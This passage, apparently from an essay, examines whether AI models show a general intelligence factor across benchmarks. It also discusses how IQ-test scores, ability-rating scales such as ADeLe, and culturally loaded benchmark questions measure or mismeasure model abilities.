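Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields. The small gap suggests that whatever makes a model good at mathematics also tends to make it good at programming. But Epoch AI warns that correlations will be higher for benchmarks that cover models with a wide range of release dates. METR's results, for instance, cover models released from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank the newest of these above the oldest.

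Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date, then keeping only the difference between each model's actual and predicted scores. In the two-generation example, this would remove the whole correlation. In his data, all ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive, and the first component still accounted for 77 per cent of the variation. If the five benchmarks were unrelated, that figure would exceed 41 per cent by chance only about one time in twenty with 19 models. So newer models being better at everything explains part of the general factor but not most of it.

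He also compared models released close together. Among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation. Among seven from April to September 2024, it accounted for 77 per cent. He had only four models from after that, with scores on four benchmarks, and the figure for these was 64 per cent. Krakauer interprets this as the fall of the general factor as developers began to specialise instead of simply making models bigger.

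This is possible, but seven models per period are too few to show it. Rising scores could also explain some of the fall more simply. The models' average score rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two earlier periods. When most models approach full marks, their scores differ less, and chance errors make up more of the remaining differences. The correlations would then fall even if no developer had specialised. Krakauer himself treats the figure of 64 per cent as only descriptive.

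### Allowing for the size of the model

Even models released on the same day may differ greatly in size, because companies often sell a large model and a cheaper small one. Researchers measure size by the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger models usually do better on most tasks. Burnell and colleagues found that size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, 0.49 with predicting the next word and 0.51 with reasoning.

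In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) argues that ordinary factor analysis confuses a language model's size with its ability. Ordinary factor analysis explains scores by abilities but doesn't explain the abilities themselves. Kearns added size as one cause of them. When Kearns fitted this version to results from Hugging Face's ranking, the dominant factor disappeared, which suggests that it had largely reflected size. The new version also fitted the data better, even after accounting for its complexity, and left several narrower abilities that were easier to interpret.

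A general factor that stands in for model size could still reflect a real cause. Nobody has found a physical property that explains most of human g. If size explains most of the general factor in AI models, we have learned something about why that factor exists, but not whether there is a single general ability. A larger model might have more of one ability that every task requires, or it might separately remember more facts, write more grammatically and make fewer arithmetic mistakes.

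### Two explanations for the same scores

Epoch describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

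Suppose that improving a model's programming does nothing for its translation, so developers have to spend money on each separately. One company spends $10 million on each, another spends $5 million on each and a third spends $1 million on each. Their models' scores in programming and translation will be closely correlated because the companies that spend more on one also spend more on the other. If customers stopped paying for translation and some companies neglected it, the correlation would weaken.

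In the contingent world, value judgements influence the choice of benchmarks and also help to create the correlations, because companies decide which abilities are worth paying for. In human intelligence testing, by contrast, a psychologist's opinions about which abilities matter can influence which tests she uses, but they don't make people with large vocabularies better at rotating shapes.

Epoch treats its second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming and long tasks did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnell and colleagues found something similar in older models. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting the next word, which would not happen if a single ability determined both.

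Krakauer also concluded that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, but his evidence is weaker than it looks. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative. However, the first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it left roughly how far each score was above or below the model's own average. These five differences have to add up to about zero, so if one is positive, the others must be negative on balance. If the leftover scores were pure noise of similar size, their correlations would average −0.25, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24. Competition mathematics and advanced science stayed positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and programming. These exceptions are more informative, because they suggest that there are some narrower abilities below the general factor.

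A better test would be to give models an unusual task that developers had not prepared them for and see whether the general factor predicts their scores. Piaget's tasks served this purpose for human intelligence. Epoch suggests such a test but points out that outsiders don't know what developers have put in the training data, so they can't easily tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

Which explanation is right hardly matters for predicting scores on another ordinary benchmark. The general factor is real in the sense that it summarises scores well, and that makes it useful for choosing a model. The explanation matters much more for predicting how a model will do at a job that no developer has trained it for. A high score is a good reason to expect success if the deep explanation is right, but under the contingent one it may mainly show that the developer worked hard on many other things.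 The truth is probably a mixture of the two, and we cannot tell from the studies so far how much each contributes.

### Uneven abilities

Haznitrama and colleagues ran a test similar to the one Epoch suggests. They adapted three tests that psychologists use to study particular mental functions and gave them to ten models. The models' average results correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, which supports a general factor. But results on one part, pattern puzzles presented as pictures, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. Both figures are uncertain with so few models, but a general factor drawn mostly from written tests may be a poor measure of how well a model reasons about pictures.

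Another test asked models to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes they should have known were empty. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when given only a picture of the boxes, and 0.99 when the researchers added a written description that contained no new information. People did about equally well with pictures and with words, so the difficulty came from the models rather than the task.

A factor describes differences between models, not everything that a single model can or cannot do. Models can therefore be described as having between one and three abilities and still be "jagged", meaning very good at some things and surprisingly bad at others. The team behind ADeLe, another method of testing AI, goes too far in arguing that these descriptions are inconsistent. If every model in a study scored zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, the correlations between the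 other scores would not change, and the general factor could look as strong as ever.

The ADeLe Team points out that an ability cannot appear as a factor if all the models in a generation have it or all of them lack it. If some models in the next generation gain the ability, a new factor may appear even though the ability itself has not changed. This is less of a problem with people, because the range of human abilities changes slowly.

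### Rating the questions

ADeLe therefore starts with the questions instead of comparing models with each other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which introduced the method, appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026. The preprint describes 18 scales, which cover abilities such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. Experts wrote a description of each level on each scale, and a language model uses these descriptions to rate how much of each ability a question requires.

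A question about the dose of a drug might require a high level of medical knowledge, a moderate level of arithmetic and very little attention. The researchers then measure how a model's success rate falls as the required level of each ability rises, which gives the model an 18-part profile. Unlike values on Epoch's index, these profiles don't change when researchers add new models, because each model is measured against a fixed scale.

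The team tested whether these ratings could predict which questions a model would get right. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, on kinds of task that were new to the prediction method, the method gave the correctly answered question the better chance of success 73 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on which of the 15 models it was predicting, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. One scale, how long a person would need for the task, predicted success well by itself, much as METR's time horizon does, but the team says that adding the other scales improved the predictions substantially.

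The ratings can also show what a benchmark measures. For 14 benchmarks, the team compared the abilities the designers claimed to test with those the questions actually measured. Nine of the benchmarks, including questions from American admission tests for universities and law schools, scored zero. A low score doesn't make a benchmark useless, but it is a reason to doubt its name, because a test called "reasoning" may mostly measure factual knowledge.

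ADeLe still depends on somebody's choice of abilities. The team took its 18 from theories that psychologists developed largely for people, so the ratings may miss what makes a task that is easy for people hard for a machine. The team replies that the initial list matters less than one might think, as long as researchers check which scales predict a model's results and drop the ones that don't. This is a reasonable answer for prediction, and it means that evidence can show the list to be wrong, which isn't true of a list chosen only for its importance. But if one model is stronger in medicine and another in law, their profiles don't show which is better overall, just as Ana's and Ben's subtest scores didn't.

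## What human IQ tests and culturally loaded questions show about AI systems

Giving AI systems the tests that people take seems simpler, since those tests already have human norms. The television producer Maxim Lott does this on his website, TrackingAI. According to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it uses a public test from Mensa Norway, a branch of the society for people with high IQ scores, and an "Offline Test" with unpublished questions.

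In July 2026 two versions of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, scored 136 on the Offline Test, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 130, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). A person with an IQ of 136 scores higher than about 99 per cent of the population.

### The same puzzles in pictures and in words

The Mensa Norway test consists of 35 picture puzzles much like Raven's matrices. TrackingAI gives the pictures to models that can process images and gives the others a description in words, as Mreža's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) explains. It tests some models both ways. These are some of the results for April 2026 from Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* (2026):

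| | Pictures | Words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 145 | 73 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 139 | 133 |
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 133 | 145 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 132 | 141 |
| GPT-5.3 | 109 | 136 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82 | 130 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 110 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scores higher than about 98 per cent of people when it is given the puzzles in words and higher than about 12 per cent when it is given them in pictures.

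The 73 for GPT-5.4 Pro is probably a mistake or a technical failure. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported a score of 150 for the same model on the public Mensa Norway test. Money.bg (2026) gives 73 to both GPT-5.4 Pro and its successor, GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 130 on the Offline Test. According to WikiJob, the Mensa Norway test only reports scores between 85 and 145, so neither 73 nor 150 can have come from its ordinary scoring. Mensa Norway's *IQ testing* offers the online version for practice, and a practice test doesn't need to measure extreme scores well.

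Errors in reading the pictures explain the other gaps. *AIs ranked by IQ*, a 2024 account of early tests of this kind, reports that GPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a puzzle but had misread the picture. The puzzles were therefore described precisely enough that a clever blind person could, in theory, draw them. With these descriptions, GPT-4 averaged 13 correct answers over two attempts, after failing the picture version.

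But describing a puzzle also solves part of it. Someone who looks at a grid of figures has to notice that the number of lines matters and their thickness doesn't. If the description mentions "two lines inside a square" and leaves out the thickness, the model no longer has to work out that thickness is irrelevant.

Whether to use 82 or 130 as Claude Opus 4.6's score depends on whether we want the score to reflect how well it interprets pictures. An examiner testing a blind woman would use words, and nobody would think her blindness made her less intelligent. A company that wants a model to check engineering drawings should care more about the 82.

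### Practice and published questions

A model's training data may also have included the public questions and their answers. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on that test in 2025 but only 116 on the Offline Test. We would expect this gap if o3 had learned some of the answers, but also if the Offline Test was harder or had stricter norms. To distinguish these explanations, someone could give both tests to people who had seen neither. If they also scored 20 points lower on the Offline Test, the gap would be no evidence that o3 had seen the answers.

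Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai argued in 2024, much as Chollet did, that when developers train a system on the kind of task it will be tested on, a high score shows artificial achievement, or expertise, rather than artificial intelligence. They define intelligence, in people and machines, as the maximum capacity to achieve new goals.

By this standard, keeping the questions secret isn't enough. An unpublished matrix puzzle is a new question, but it isn't a new type of question for a model trained on hundreds of others. The distinction is a good one, but it separates machines from people less sharply than it might seem to, because vocabulary tests measure what people have learned, and a few minutes of teaching changed how the Tanzanian children ranked. Still, psychologists have a rough idea of how much practice most test takers have had, while AI companies seldom publish enough about their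 training data for outsiders to judge how much practice a model has had.

### Wechsler's test for adults

In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave six older models a fuller test, adapted from parts of the fourth edition of Wechsler's adult test. Trained clinical psychologists marked the answers. The researchers left out the tasks that require hands, so the models got no score for processing speed.

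| | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

GPT-4o's three scores average 116, which would suggest a fairly bright adult, but hardly any adult has scores this uneven. If verbal and perceptual scores correlate at 0.6 among people, the standard deviation of the gap between them is 15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.6)), or 13.4 points. GPT-4o's gap of 83 points is more than six times that, and on a bell curve fewer than one person in a billion would have a gap as large. An IQ score is a useful summary of a person partly because the gaps between one person's abilities are usually much smaller.

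Working memory scores have another problem. When an examiner reads out a string of digits, the person has to remember them. A language model can still process the digits in its input while it produces the answer, which is more like letting a person read them from a sheet of paper. A score of 150 therefore doesn't show that the model has an exceptional memory in the human sense.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues then wrote harder tasks, with strings of up to 1,600 digits. They also wrote 39 algebra problems about balanced scales and presented each in words and in pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 90 per cent of the problems in words and 69 per cent in pictures. The researchers see such gaps as signs of a fundamental limit in how the models are built. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97 per cent in both forms, which is evidence against such a limit. The researchers also describe progress at spotting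 what is missing from a picture as largely stagnant, although accuracy rose from 53 per cent for the oldest Gemini model to 80 per cent for the newest. Models from 2024 were weak at tasks with pictures, but most of that weakness may have been temporary.

### Why a human norm does not transfer

An IQ score of 136 gives someone's rank among people, and we can infer other things from it only because of what people are like. Someone who solves the hardest matrix puzzles can almost certainly read a clock. But test makers drop questions that nearly everyone gets right, so IQ tests leave out many simple tasks that an AI system may unexpectedly fail. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) quotes a critic who said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still failed a clock-reading test half the time.

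Google DeepMind has since made a test of this neglected kind, called Humanity's First Exam. According to *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026), it checks whether models answer simple questions correctly every time, even when the wording changes slightly. Such a test is informative about machines that can do advanced mathematics but still make basic mistakes.

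A human norm would apply to a model only if the test had measurement invariance between people and machines, meaning that it measured the same ability in the same way in both. Suppose that the logarithm of the odds of a right answer is ability minus difficulty, and that an easy question has a difficulty of −2 and a hard one a difficulty of 2. A person with a 50 per cent chance on the hard question has an ability of 2, and so has a 98 per cent chance on the easy one. If a model has a 50 per cent chance on both, no single value for its ability fits both results. The model could still get the same total as some person, but the total would not mean the same thing.

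There is some evidence that questions work differently for models than for people. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues asked Gemini models for the meanings of 184 words, most of them rare. People find rare words harder because they have seldom met them, but the models found them about as easy as common ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models got at least 96 per cent of the words right, which left little room for a difference. In 2025 Alona Strugatski and Giora Alexandron found clearer signs in multiple-choice exams. They looked for sets of answers that were unlikely for a person of any ability, such as right answers to hard questions combined with wrong answers to easy ones. This helped them tell leading chatbots' answers from students' answers.

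In *What is the IQ of artificial intelligence?* (2025), Warne goes further and says that giving a machine an IQ score has no scientific basis, because IQ depends on human cognitive processes and these systems only predict patterns in language. He is right about current scores, but his reason is weaker than the one about invariance. Two people can solve a puzzle by different methods and both deserve credit. The meaning of a machine's score depends on whether solving the puzzle goes along with the same other abilities in machines as in people, and researchers can check that without settling whether a machine understands anything.

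Another paper from 2025, *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, reports tests of nine language models on tasks based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. The answers were marked both as right or wrong and by the judgement of another language model. The two sets of marks hardly agreed, even on factual knowledge. The paper takes this as proof that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model cannot apply to language models at all, and that applying a theory of human abilities to machines is a category error.

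The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. If two teachers gave very different marks to the same exams, we would look for a fault in the marking before deciding that the pupils had no abilities. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model describes differences between people, not how a brain produces an answer, so a difference between brains and computers can't by itself rule the model out. In Haznitrama and colleagues' study, AI models' results on psychologists' tests agreed quite well with their results on standard benchmarks, which would be surprising if human tests were meaningless for machines. Researchers need to check each ability separately, and some will probably pass.

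### IQ scores without an IQ test

In May 2026 the engineer and investor Ryan Shea launched AI IQ, a site that assigns IQ scores to AI models based on 12 benchmarks rather than an IQ test. The benchmarks fall into four groups: abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. Shea drew curves by hand to convert each benchmark result to an IQ score, and the overall score is the plain average of the four group scores. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 came first with about 136, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 132, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with about 131, and Claude Opus 4.6 with 129.

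The curves take the place of a reference sample, because nobody has given these 12 benchmarks to a representative sample of people. Most people would score close to zero on research-level mathematics. So somebody has to decide what IQ score a given result is worth. If Shea decided that a certain result in mathematics was worth 130 instead of 145, a model with that result would lose 3.75 points overall (15 ÷ 4), which is more than the gap of about three points between the second model and the fifth.

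Shea made other decisions out of caution. He limits how far an easy benchmark can raise a model's score. He also lowers the score when a model hasn't taken a benchmark, so that no company can gain by leaving out bad results, but this can make a model look less intelligent because nobody has tested it.

The site also publishes an "EQ", for emotional intelligence, which partly depends on a benchmark in which Claude marks other models' answers. Because Claude might favour models from Anthropic, its maker, Shea takes 200 points off their ratings on that benchmark. The ratings work like chess ratings, so losing 200 points turns an even match into one that the model should win only about 24 per cent of the time. If Claude favours Anthropic's models by less than 200 points, the correction biases the ratings against them.

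Supporters found the charts easier to follow than long tables of benchmark results. Critics said AI models' abilities are too uneven for one number, and one complained of a "complete lack of transparency". That was a little unfair, since the site lists its benchmarks and shows the shape of each curve, but it doesn't publish the underlying data or the exact formulas. *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale* reports that the site calls its IQ a metaphor. The metaphor is harmless for someone who only wants to know that GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo, which got about 75. But scores of 75 and 136 also suggest a comparison with people, and GPT-4 Turbo could write a competent essay on almost any subject, which few people with an IQ of 75 can do.

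### People and models on one scale

Collecting people's results on the same benchmarks is a better way to compare models with people. In 2026 researchers did this with an extended version of Epoch's index. They added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, and treated each group as another test taker.

A single scale didn't work because most people score nearly full marks on abstract visual puzzles and do little better than guessing on advanced science questions, while many models do the reverse. The researchers therefore used four scales, for fluid reasoning, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks on a computer, and older question-and-answer benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers each, educated people from outside the field scored 22 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, while experts scored 81 per cent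 and the best model 95. On a chemistry benchmark, experts scored 43 per cent and the best model 81. Models scored above every human group on the science scale, though the researchers think this shows how much models can recall across a whole field more than how well they could do research.

The results for fluid reasoning were much less certain. The researchers had results for only about 6 per cent of the possible pairings of test taker and benchmark, an average of six per test taker. The data alone fitted several different sets of scales. To get a stable answer, the researchers assumed that newer models in a family tend to be better than older ones, and that experts are at least as good as educated generalists at everything. The second assumption is a reasonable rule of thumb, since mental abilities correlate among people, but a chemist may not be as good as a historian at visual puzzles.

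Even with these assumptions, the calculation had two solutions that fitted the scores equally well. In six of ten runs, it placed the best models between the average person and the experts at fluid reasoning. In the other four, it placed them below the average person. More results from people on these benchmarks would help to show whether the models had passed the average person.

### Questions that assume Western knowledge

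AI benchmarks can depend on culture even more than IQ tests do, because many of them are made from school and professional exams. MMLU, one of the most widely used, has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including American history and law. In 2024 Shivalika Singh and colleagues examined 2,850 of its questions and judged that 28 per cent required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. About 85 per cent of the questions that required knowledge of geography concerned North America or Europe. The models' ranking also changed depending on whether the researchers used the culturally dependent questions or the others.

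An overall score can hide such a weakness. If a model scores 20 percentage points lower than its rival on that 28 per cent of questions and the same on the rest, it will be only 5.6 points behind overall, and someone might conclude that it is slightly less capable at everything.

Translating a benchmark doesn't change what the questions are about. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported a score of 85.5 per cent on MMLU in English and 77 per cent on a Korean translation. A year later, Guijin Son and colleagues tested GPT-4 on questions from original Korean exams, and it scored below 60 per cent. The translated test had therefore overestimated how well GPT-4 could answer questions that Koreans set for each other.

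Culture may not explain the whole gap of at least 17 points between the two Korean tests, because the Korean exams may have been harder. To separate the effects of language and content, researchers would also have to test GPT-4 on an English translation of the Korean exams. If it did much better in English, the Korean language would be a large part of the problem, whereas a similar score would mean that the difficulty was in the content.

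Later models have narrowed the gap between languages on translated questions, at least for widely spoken languages. In 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 90 per cent on MMLU in languages such as Spanish and Arabic, and about 81 per cent in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak in West Africa. The model therefore made nearly twice as many mistakes in Yoruba, though some of these may come from faulty translation. Translated questions also don't test how well the model knows Nigerian law or history.

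### When cultural knowledge is the ability being tested

An IQ question about nickels can unfairly lower the score of a child who has never seen one, and the child may lose a school place as a result. A language model has no such place to lose, but its users may be wronged if a company relies on an American benchmark and sells them a system that works badly in their language. A low score on a test in Yoruba may be an accurate and useful measurement of how badly the system would serve Yoruba speakers.

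The same question can be biased for one purpose and fair for another. A question about the US Constitution is a fair test of a model that will assist American lawyers. It is biased if used to compare the reasoning of two models, one trained mostly on English text and the other mostly on Chinese. The second model might reason just as well and get the question wrong only because its training data included fewer American legal documents. To compare reasoning, a test maker should prefer questions that supply all the necessary facts, or check whether models that do equally well on other reasoning tasks also do equally well on this one.

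Someone has to decide whose culture to include even in a benchmark of cultural knowledge. Giving each country an equal share of the questions would favour small countries, while weighting countries by population would leave Iceland with almost no questions. Weighting them by the number of paying customers would favour rich countries. A company could avoid this choice by publishing a separate score for each language and region. A hospital in Lagos could then look up the results for Yoruba and for Nigerian medicine, which a global average would hide.
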